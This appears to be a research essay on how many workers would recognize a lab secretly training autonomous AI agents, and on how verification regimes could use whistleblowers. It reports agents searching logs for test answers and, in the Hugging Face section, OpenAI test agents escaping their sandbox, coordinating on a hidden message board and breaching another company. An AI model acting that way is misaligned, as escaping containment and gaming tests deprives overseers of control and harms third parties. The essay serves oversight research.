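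The sandbox team can learn more from repairs than from normal operation. According to Huang and colleagues, one agent searched every file on its machine and triggered a fault that crashed the operating system. Other agents searched the platform's logs for leftover answers. Somebody had to read the commands to explain these events, and an engineer who finds a model looking for answers can reasonably conclude that something is grading it. When an agent crashes its sandbox, DeepSeek's platform reports the crash to the reinforcement learning software, which counts the attempt as a failure. Whoever maintains that connection knows that reinforcement learning is one of the platform's uses.

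Engineers who store rollouts can do much of their work from file sizes, owners and deletion dates, but someone with permission to open the files could learn far more. The DeepSeek-V4 system records every sandbox command and its result, in order, so that engineers can replay a past session exactly. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a report on another training system, describes a monitoring tool that records rollouts because inspecting them by hand is inconvenient. Not every system keeps such a history. Yan and colleagues list the lack of request logs among the limits of Amazon's service.

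Some of the people who can see the sandboxes work for other companies. *Agent Lightning v1.0* names several training systems that rent sandboxes from commercial providers such as Modal and E2B. A provider's staff could notice thousands of sandboxes starting at once, but the customer would hold the trainer and the model's weights.

### Testing, serving users and making synthetic data

Each of these observations has other possible explanations. The laboratory might be testing a product, serving customers, or generating synthetic data, which consists of examples a model produces for later training. The table compares what an engineer would normally expect to find in each case.

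| Observation | Product testing | Serving users | Generating synthetic data | Agentic RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many actions in sandboxes | Yes, if the product uses tools | Yes, if the product uses tools | Often | Yes |
| Many attempts at the same task | Usually a few | Rarely | Often | Yes |
| Automatic scores | Yes | Rarely | Often, to select good examples | Yes |
| Scores go to a trainer during the run | No | No | No | Yes |
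| Rollout servers repeatedly receive changed weights | No | Only when the company updates the product | No | Yes |

Product testing is the work that most resembles training. Huang and colleagues write that an evaluation follows much the same path as a training rollout, except that its results measure the model without changing it. OpenAI's container service for testing models also handled training runs. Environments used for training and evaluation can also produce synthetic data, according to *INTELLECT-3* (2025), a report from the company Prime Intellect.

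The number of attempts per task gives an engineer some evidence of whether a job is a test. DeepSeek tested V4.1-Flash with eight attempts per task on one programming benchmark and three on another, so 64 attempts at each of 1,000 tasks would be a lot for a test. But a tester could still have ordered that many to measure a small difference between two models.

Recognizing the tasks can be misleading. The 122 Amazon training runs used SWE-bench Verified, a well-known benchmark of programming problems. A sandbox engineer who recognized it could have made the reasonable but wrong guess that Amazon was only running tests.

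Serving users is easier to rule out, partly because of the timing of requests. When two of the Amazon runs started together, they requested 132 new sandboxes in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second over that series of runs. In one run, about 80 percent of requests for the same starting environment came less than ten seconds apart. Customers are unlikely to request copies of the same broken program so close together. But an engineer who sees only the model servers may not notice the difference, because the rollout servers described in *GLM-5* (2026) accept requests in the same way as an ordinary service for users. Idle sandboxes don't distinguish the two cases either. Those in the Amazon runs spent 74 to 91 percent of their time waiting for the model, and a coding product for customers would involve similar waits.

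Engineers would find it difficult to rule out synthetic data generation if updated weights returned to the rollout servers after days instead of minutes. A laboratory might make 64 attempts at each task with an unchanged model, keep the successful ones, train the next model to imitate them, and then repeat the process with the new model. An engineer could correctly call each batch synthetic data, even though the whole process could train a capable agent. Whether this distinction matters depends on whether the rule forbids only reinforcement learning or the training of agents by any method.

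### Who sees enough to exclude them

To exclude all three explanations for a particular run, an engineer would have to follow the scores from the sandboxes to the trainer and the changed weights back to the rollout servers. Seeing the weights return would not be enough. In the last stage of training V4.1-Flash, the rollout servers also needed updated weights, although the model was not learning from task scores. It learned by matching the predictions of more than 40 "teacher" models on its own attempts.

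The engineers who maintain the RL software can usually see the whole loop, as can whoever is on call when a run stalls. They can't solve some problems by looking at only one part of it. DeepSeek's staff found that short attempts finished first and filled the early training batches, which could bias the model toward brief answers. To correct this, they limited how many attempts from each dataset could run at once, and sometimes discarded short attempts that had finished early. Somebody had to integrate information about the datasets, the length of the attempts and the progress of the training.

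Even these engineers may not know the tasks well. *Relax* (2026), a report on another RL system, describes a design that deliberately separates the tasks from the infrastructure, so that researchers can change a task without rewriting the infrastructure. Researchers write the rollout logic, scoring rules and tool connections in their own workspace, while the infrastructure moves data and weights. An infrastructure engineer could therefore be certain that a model was learning to use tools without knowing how many trades it was learning. At DeepSeek, AI agents now build and check many of the environments, so fewer employees may have read them.

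A researcher who chooses the mix of tasks for a training run sees all of them together, so she can more easily distinguish an autonomous agent from a narrow tool. The scoring rule may also help. DeepSeek trained one version of its system with a bonus for delegating work to other agents and communicating with them. Anyone who read that rule would have strong evidence that the model was meant to organize work on its own, while a colleague who replaced failed disks in the same cluster would have almost none.

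### Secrecy inside the laboratories

In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was restricting what employees could learn about one another's projects, a practice known as "information tenting". According to The Decoder's summary, employees developing OpenAI's o1 model, codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that this applied to conversations in communal office spaces. It also repeats an insider's complaint that "You either had everything or nothing", and says OpenAI later refined the policy.

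SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) attributes the story to several unnamed people close to OpenAI. These outlets were all summarizing the same newspaper article, so they confirm what it reported but are not independent evidence that it was right. The account is plausible for a company worried about spies and competitors. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*, OpenAI had been strengthening its security since 2024 and sped up that work after DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025.

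A rule of this kind limits what outsiders can learn about a project but leaves the people inside relatively free to talk to each other. If the insider was right about "everything or nothing", an engineer OpenAI admitted to the project could have learned a lot about it, much as Klaus Fuchs did through his authorized access at Los Alamos. An engineer outside the project might have known that Strawberry existed and that she was not supposed to ask about it. She could have kept its machines running without knowing what the model was learning.

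In 2026 Huang and colleagues described a system of permissions at DeepSeek that determines who can create or delete a project's sandboxes and change its limits. These permissions do not stop colleagues from discussing the project. Employees may also not know about an important project even when nobody has forbidden them to discuss it. For example, many at Google DeepMind reportedly did not know about the company's classified military contract.

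### The delay in tracing the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. Some of the agents escaped from their isolated environment and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, looking for material to help them solve the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

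OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own systems on July 19. The next day it concluded that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. By then the attack had been over for a week, although the agents had been running on OpenAI's machines throughout.

Some employees had seen signs of trouble much earlier. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI writes that around May 26 an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security alert led responders to the message board again. They traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

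On July 5, after a shared software service failed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed several weaknesses, and the tests resumed on July 7. The leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between the agents mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

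OpenAI wrote this account of its own failure, but its admission that employees had seen the warnings is more credible because it reflects badly on the company. The responders had enough access to examine the machines and connect the alert to a particular test. They may have found it easy to treat the activity as a local fault because unusual network behavior is less surprising in a test of hacking skills. To see the larger danger, somebody had to connect events from several weeks and ask what the agents might do next.

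In this case, AI systems acted in ways the company failed to notice in time; managers were not hiding a program from their staff. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether employees would overlook a secret project, which at least some people would have to plan and direct. It is better evidence that a record can be stored, and even partly read, without anyone understanding what happened.

### The employees' letter

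A week after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of several AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. It concerns the ability to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in CNN, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). More than 1,200 people had signed by July 29 (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). A few days later the total was 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026).

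The letter's signers evidently knew that their industry was trying to automate its own research, but they could have learned this without reading any rollouts, because the companies were racing one another in public. A company that trained agents in defiance of a ban would keep quiet about it, so the letter is poor evidence of how many employees would recognize such a project from their own jobs.

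The number of signatures is also a poor measure of how many employees know the aim today. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reports that Andrew Trask counted 1,095 signers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including DeepMind, on the evening of July 28. That was about 4 percent of the staff he estimated from LinkedIn, ranging from about 2 percent at Google to nearly 10 percent at Anthropic. The other 96 percent may have disagreed with the letter, feared for their jobs or not yet seen it, and any of them could still have understood what their employers were building.

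## What the cases share, where they differ, and how many people had to know

Workers in every case knew their own task but differed in how much they knew about the product and its purpose. The last two rows of the table describe commercial work with no known violation, so their final column lists how outsiders learned about the work.

| Workers and their task | Product | Purpose | What hid the rest | Who integrated the parts | How the truth emerged |
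|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge operators, who watched meters and turned knobs | Mostly unknown | Known roughly, as secret war work | Badges, code words, divided plans | Senior engineers and scientists, Groves's staff | The government announced the bomb in August 1945 |
| Los Alamos theorists, who calculated how the bomb would work | Known | Known | Little inside the laboratory; limits on production details from other sites | The theorists themselves, including Fuchs | Spies told the Soviet Union during the war |
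| Biopreparat trainees and technicians, who grew microbes | Known to trainees, hidden from pesticide workers | Officially defense | Civilian fronts, cover stories, nested zones | Institute directors and agency managers | Pasechnik defected in 1989; Yeltsin admitted the program in 1992 |
| Silver Pharm junior researchers, who treated poisoned rats | Supposedly antidotes | Supposedly to help victims of chemical attacks | The antidote story, a commercial company | Probably senior staff and military clients | A former employee spoke to reporters in 2026; the weapons allegation is unproven |
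| Project Maven labelers, who marked objects in overhead images | Known roughly, as image recognition | Unknown, like the customer | Subcontractors, an anonymous platform | Google's engineers | Google employees protested and the press reported it in 2018 |
| AI raters and environment writers, who score replies or build exercises | Sometimes known | Partly known | Codenames, nondisclosure agreements, many suppliers | Researchers who choose the tasks for a training run | Leaks, interviews, suppliers' advertising |
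| AI infrastructure engineers, who run the training machines | Often known | Depends on the job | Limits on access, division of labor | RL software engineers and researchers | Laboratories published technical reports |

### Integrators, safety staff and talkative colleagues

Each program needed people who combined the parts, and most of the detailed revelations came from them. Fuchs could describe a plutonium bomb because he had helped to design it, and Pasechnik could describe a network of weapons laboratories because he directed one of them. Junior workers could usually reveal much less, even after years of working close to the secret. Zavyalova, the veterinarian at Silver Pharm, worked near military officers but became suspicious only after she had emigrated and her husband looked the company up online.

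Integrators may also be the least willing to talk, since a program can vet them carefully and reward them well. Alibek learned what Biopreparat was for soon after he joined in 1975, and he stayed until 1992.

Safety work repeatedly forced managers to reveal more than they had planned. Engineers at Oak Ridge had to learn why uranium in water was dangerous, and at OpenAI the people who answered security alerts had to look at what the agents were doing. But people who learn about a hazard tend to learn more about the product than about its purpose, as did the nurse who checked workers for cuts at Omutninsk.

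Colleagues also told each other things that the rules forbade or did not cover. Alibek picked up information from missile officers on a smoking break, and Laura Nolan, the Google engineer in Dublin, heard about Maven from a coworker. Workers on labeling platforms probably learn less this way, since they are often strangers and what they share online is mostly about pay and instructions.

The truth usually came out too late to stop the work. British intelligence got Pasechnik's account sixteen years after Biopreparat began, and Silver Pharm had closed before Zavyalova spoke. Maven came out much faster. Google's wider staff learned of the contract after five months, and four months later the company announced that it would not renew it. The people who knew who the customer was worked alongside thousands who objected, and could tell them over an internal network. A ban on training agents would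 need violations to come out at closer to that speed, because a forbidden training run might take only months.

### War, law and cover stories

The operators at Oak Ridge approved of what they believed was the purpose of their work. Their silence is therefore poor evidence of how people would behave in peacetime if they thought their employer was breaking a rule.

The law determines what a witness has to recognize. A Maven labeler who learned the customer's name might have objected, but she would not have discovered a violation. A Biopreparat technician would have had to tell a forbidden weapon from permitted vaccine research. AI workers would face a similar problem if a rule allowed tools but banned autonomous agents.

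The people running a banned program also have to deal with insiders who recognize what it is. The KGB officer at Omutninsk told recruits that the Americans were cheating on the treaty, a claim that even Alibek could not check for sixteen years. A company that broke a ban on agents could tell its researchers that a competitor was cheating too. They would probably find this plausible and would have no way to inspect the competitor's computers.

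Silence and cover stories affect workers differently. Supervisors at Oak Ridge constantly reminded the women that there was a secret, and some people there tried to guess it. But the junior staff at Silver Pharm had an explanation for most of what they saw.

Of these programs, Biopreparat most closely resembles an AI company that secretly broke such a ban, because both could hide behind a permitted activity. In most countries, though, an AI researcher can resign, move to a competitor and talk to a reporter at the risk of a lawsuit, while a Soviet scientist risked prison or worse.

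All these programs eventually came to light, at least in part, so they cannot show how often a secret program stays secret.

### A formula for keeping secrets

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how long a secret can last among a given number of people. He wanted to test popular conspiracy theories, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings. When the number of people stays constant, his formula is

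P = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here P is the chance that the secret comes out within t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of exposing it in a year, whether on purpose or by accident. If people act independently, the chance that nobody exposes the secret in a year is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Grimes treats this as the average number of exposures per year and uses the exponential to convert it into a chance over t years.

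Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed. One was PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013. Another was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. The third was unsound forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did.

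For PRISM, Grimes set t at six years and N at 30,000, the agency's entire staff. A 50 percent chance of exposure over six years requires a yearly rate of ln 2 ÷ 6, or about 0.1155. The chance that all 30,000 people keep quiet for a year is then 0.8845, and the 30,000th root of that number is the chance that any one person keeps quiet. Subtracting the root from 1 gives p, the yearly chance that one person exposes the program, as 4.09 in a million, which matches the published figure. The same method gives 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. Grimes used the lowest value to give the conspirators the benefit of the doubt.

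With that value of p, a secret known to 130,000 people, about the peak workforce of the Manhattan Project, has a 71 percent chance of coming out within three years. If 1,000 people know it, the chance is 1.2 percent. The FBI value raises the chance for 1,000 people to 48 percent, so the result depends heavily on p.

The formula makes secrets kept by large groups look slightly safer than they should. The term in square brackets can never exceed 1, so even a secret known to a billion people would have only a 63 percent chance of coming out in the first year. If 130,000 people each had an independent 4.09-in-a-million chance of exposing the secret every year, the chance of exposure over three years would be about 80 percent. For 1,000 people, this calculation and the formula agree.

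### What the formula gets wrong

Few people would argue that 130,000 people knew about the atomic bomb. Grimes accepts that N should include only people with adequate knowledge of a deception, but his examples use whole workforces, including NASA's 411,000 employees and contractors in 1965 for the moon landings. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that a faked landing might have required only a few hundred people to know enough to reveal it. For 300 people, Grimes's formula gives a 6 percent chance of exposure within fifty years.

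The same problem affects p. Most NSA employees probably did not know about PRISM, as Grimes concedes. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 did, each was about thirty times as likely to expose it as the original estimate implies, and p rises to 123 in a million. A secret shared by 1,000 people then has a 29 percent chance of coming out within three years, compared with 1.2 percent under the original estimate. The 1.2 percent figure is mistaken because p was estimated from the entire staff but applied only to people who know the secret.

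A different bias raises p. Grimes could use only secrets that had come out, because nobody can count the ones that have not. He admits that this may make p too high but thinks his other cautious choices outweigh it. Hagen finds the sample too small and too mixed to support a general figure. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their results in medical journals, while PRISM was kept secret. Nobody knows the size of either bias, so Grimes claims too much when he calls 4 in a million a lower limit.

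The formula also assumes that a single leak is enough to expose a secret. Hagen points out that in 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, described the company's cooperation with the NSA. He adds that two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden did. These disclosures attracted some attention but changed little. In Hagen's view, Snowden succeeded because he had proof. Peter Buxtun tried several times to expose the Tuskegee study before he succeeded in 1972.

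The Manhattan Project is an even clearer example. The Army investigated more than 1,500 cases of loose talk and leaked information. With 125,000 workers over three years, that is about 4 cases per 1,000 workers per year, roughly a thousand times Grimes's p. Most cases were trivial, and none exposed the bomb to the public. So p is better understood as the chance that someone discloses something that others believe and act on, which is much rarer than talking.

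Grimes also treats each person's chance of disclosing the secret as independent, although colleagues share the same managers, loyalties and fears. Suppose nobody ever talked in half of all programs, while each person's risk of talking in the other half was double Grimes's figure. The average risk per person would be the same, but the chance that a secret known to 130,000 people came out within three years would fall from 71 to 43 percent. Dependence can also make exposure more likely, because one person's disclosure may encourage others. Grimes acknowledges that his model leaves out such interactions.

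Grimes also made an error in the versions of his model where N changes over time, as nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, a comment on the journal's website. In some of his curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell in later years, which is impossible. The error does not affect the formula for a constant N. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the changing risk over time instead, but uses the same estimate of p.

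A changing N matters for programs with high turnover, such as the Manhattan Project, because the number of people who have ever known part of the secret keeps growing even when the workforce does not.

The formula still shows that when N is small, doubling the number of people who know roughly doubles the risk, whatever the true value of p. This gives a program's managers good reason to keep that number down and investigators good reason to estimate it.

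### Counting the people who recognize an agent

For AI, published lists of contributors are a starting point. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper on how countries could check each other's compliance, counts 287 people named in the report on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 in the one on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Google DeepMind's Gemini. The companies define a contributor differently, and their lists probably leave out many suppliers and data center staff. The lists also do not record what each contributor understood, so someone who improved the model's handling of Spanish would count the same as the person who planned the training.

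A better estimate of how many people know comes from multiplying the number of people in each role by the chance that a person in that role recognizes what the work is for, then adding the results.

A hypothetical laboratory secretly trains an autonomous agent, although the rules permit only tools. It tells most of its staff and suppliers that the product is a programming assistant supervised by a person. All the numbers below are invented, but the chances reflect how access differs between real jobs.

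| Role | People | Chance of recognizing the agent | Expected number who recognize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside raters | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Environment writers at suppliers | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Engineers who see one part of the system | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Sandbox and RL software engineers | 40 | 50% | 20 |
| Researchers who choose tasks and scoring rules | 30 | 90% | 27 |
| Managers who planned the program | 15 | 100% | 15 |
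| Total | 5,635 | | 102 |

About 2 percent of the people who contribute to the agent, an expected 102, recognize it. Of these, 62 are among the 85 researchers, managers and sandbox or RL software engineers, who are a tiny part of the workforce. Only 5 are raters, although raters make up almost nine-tenths of the workforce.

The estimate for the raters is also the least reliable. If their chance of recognition were 2 percent instead of 0.1 percent, they would add 100 people and nearly double the total. Nobody has measured these chances for any real group of AI workers. The raters' chances would not be independent, since people on the same project see the same material. If one of them noticed something and posted it in a group chat, hundreds might recognize the agent at once, but if nobody did, the number could easily be zero.

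With Grimes's lowest p, the chance of exposure within three years is 6.6 percent if all 5,635 people count and about 0.1 percent if only the 102 count. The FBI value raises the figure for the 102 to 7 percent. These results are too uncertain to use as forecasts, but they show that citing the size of the workforce to reassure the public would be misleading.

Recognition also comes in degrees. A manager who planned the violation is certain of it and may have documents, while an environment writer might think it somewhat more likely than not and be unable to name the customer. Counting each of them as one witness overstates what the writers know. An investigator who set a higher standard, such as recognition plus a supporting record, would probably exclude most of the outside workers.

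### How automation changes the number

AI systems now do some of the work that used to require people, each of whom was a potential witness. In "When AI builds itself", published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February. That estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

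These are shares of the work, not of the staff. A company whose AI writes four-fifths of its code has not necessarily dismissed four-fifths of its programmers, who may be producing more. Automation can still change how much the remaining people understand about the project. An engineer who approves a summary of an agent's changes may understand less than one who wrote the code herself, but someone who directs twenty agents across several parts of a project may understand more, because her job is now to integrate their work.

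Suppose automation cuts the invented laboratory's raters to 1,000 and its environment writers to 100, halves the numbers of engineers and researchers, and leaves all 15 managers. The workforce falls by 78 percent, to 1,225. If each person's chance of recognizing the agent is unchanged, the expected number who recognize it falls by only about half, to 52, because most of the lost jobs belonged to people who would never have noticed anything.

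However, the people left are less likely to expose the violation. Managers who planned it make up 29 percent of those who recognize it, up from 15 percent, and they have the strongest reasons to conceal it. The laboratory could also choose the remaining researchers for their loyalty, which is much easier with 15 people than with 30.

Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken methods that rely on staff, but they think some human leaders, data center workers and overseers may remain. They suggest that a rule could require developers to train automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove this behavior, but whoever did so would be another potential witness. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose storing logs of what AI systems do during AI research for a trusted inspector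 to read. The logs might be better evidence than a person's memory if the developer could not alter them.

### Combining partial accounts

People who each know only a small part of a secret program may together know enough to expose it. British analysts combined Pasechnik's answers with information they already had, and Soviet physicists could read a machinist's sketch of a bomb component alongside Fuchs's reports. In both cases, someone received all the information and knew roughly what the whole should look like.

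The pieces also have to belong to the same project, and codenames can keep suppliers' staff from knowing whether they do. Invoices, file names or package arrival times may be better evidence of this than anyone's memory. An engineer inside the laboratory could also connect two suppliers' packages if she had loaded both into the same training run.

A second, independent account can quickly strengthen a suspicion. Suppose an environment writer's description of some long exercises leads an investigator to estimate a 31 percent chance that a company is secretly training an agent. If a sandbox engineer then reports something four times as likely to be seen at a violator as at an honest toolmaker, the investigator's estimate rises to 64 percent.

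This works only if the second clue adds something new. If the engineer had only watched the model attempt the exercises the writer described, his report would confirm that the writer was telling the truth, but the investigator's estimate should stay close to 31 percent. Similarly, a hundred workers who heard the same cover story provide little more evidence than one.

Combining accounts is probably harder for AI than it was for the bomb, because a sketch of a precisely shaped component matches only a few kinds of machine, while a spreadsheet exercise could help train almost any model. An investigator therefore needs at least one person or record from inside the laboratory. The suppliers' accounts can then help show how broad the training was.

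### What verification proposals ask of witnesses

Researchers who design checks for international AI agreements often include whistleblowers and interviews, partly because neither requires new technology. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list whistleblowers among the methods a country can use without the consent of the country it suspects. They include employees, contractors and local residents who notice suspicious activity, and suggest encouraging reports with legal protection, anonymous channels and money.

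Their precedent is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's reward program. In 2016 three people reported that the investment firm Merrill Lynch was misusing customers' funds, which led to a $415 million settlement and $83 million in awards. A reward of that size could persuade someone who has recognized a violation to report it. It might also give a few workers a reason to look more closely at their own work, but it would not give an environment writer access to a customer's training runs.

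Wasil and colleagues recognize that a government might stop employees from contacting inspectors, so they suggest regular in-person interviews. They also propose inspecting AI developers through interviews and audits of documents and training records. They discuss compartmentalization mainly as a way to evade whistleblowers, through "secrecy measures" and a smaller organization. Both would work in the invented laboratory, where the managers could remove many potential witnesses by telling fewer researchers what the tasks were for.

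Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic. They call whistleblower programs and interviews "likely to be effective" and think that countries could set up either in less than a year. Inspectors' interviews with people who work on AI development would take place in neutral locations, with guarantees of privacy and safety, and whistleblowers could receive asylum. These measures address fear and lack of access, which are serious obstacles for someone with something to report, but they do not help a person who sincerely believes a cover story.

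Baker and colleagues give the most detail about who would know. For a false declaration about a known project, they list the researchers and engineers who work on it, the officials who ordered the deception, and anyone who tampers with monitoring equipment. If a company secretly used a known data center for something else, the staff who manage its computers might notice. A hidden data center would involve many more people, including builders, security guards, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff.

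Their list does not mention data labelers, raters or environment writers. This is reasonable for the rules they have in mind, which concern the use of thousands of AI chips over several months, because people outside the laboratory rarely know how many chips it uses. The omission matters more for a rule about autonomous agents, because environment writers know which actions a model is supposed to practice. In the invented laboratory, writers and raters made up about a quarter of the people expected to recognize the agent.

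To protect whistleblowers, Baker and colleagues suggest that companies regularly send employees to a building that the inspectors control. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Large companies could send only the most relevant employees. In the invented laboratory, an inspector who picked 20 of the 5,635 employees at random would have about a 31 percent chance of meeting anyone who recognized the agent. If she picked 20 of the 70 researchers and sandbox or RL software engineers, she could expect to meet about 13 who did.

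The company might give her a false list of who held those jobs. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and testing whether the people named on it know what their supposed jobs require. Impostors, or real employees who noticed that a colleague was missing from the list, could also report the deception.

Their most useful idea for a compartmentalized program is to ask employees about facts instead of violations. The company would declare details of its projects, and each employee would privately check the parts related to her own work. In one version, she reads the declarations on a computer while representatives of both sides sit where they cannot see the screen. The inspectors take a digital fingerprint of the files to check that she read the same declarations the company showed them. An operator who knows that a job used 8,000 chips can report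 that the declared figure of 2,000 is false, even if she has no idea what the job was for.

This method makes employees' knowledge of their own tasks valuable, but it works best for claims they can check. A sandbox engineer could confirm that a model had made 64,000 attempts at programming tasks even if the company was lying when it called the result a supervised tool. To make such a lie easier to detect, the declaration would have to include details that distinguish tools from agents, such as how long the model works without approval and what other tasks it practices. Different employees could then check different details. Baker and colleagues warn that with enough compartmentalization and loyalty, everyone involved might still lie successfully.

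Someone also has to collect the answers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would create a central technical body, and the United States and China would each run their own checks using their intelligence services. The body would pass everything it received to both governments, so each could compare an engineer's account with intercepted messages or satellite images. But an engineer who knew of her own country's violation might say nothing for fear that her government would learn her name, so the treaty would need to keep witnesses' identities out of the shared information.
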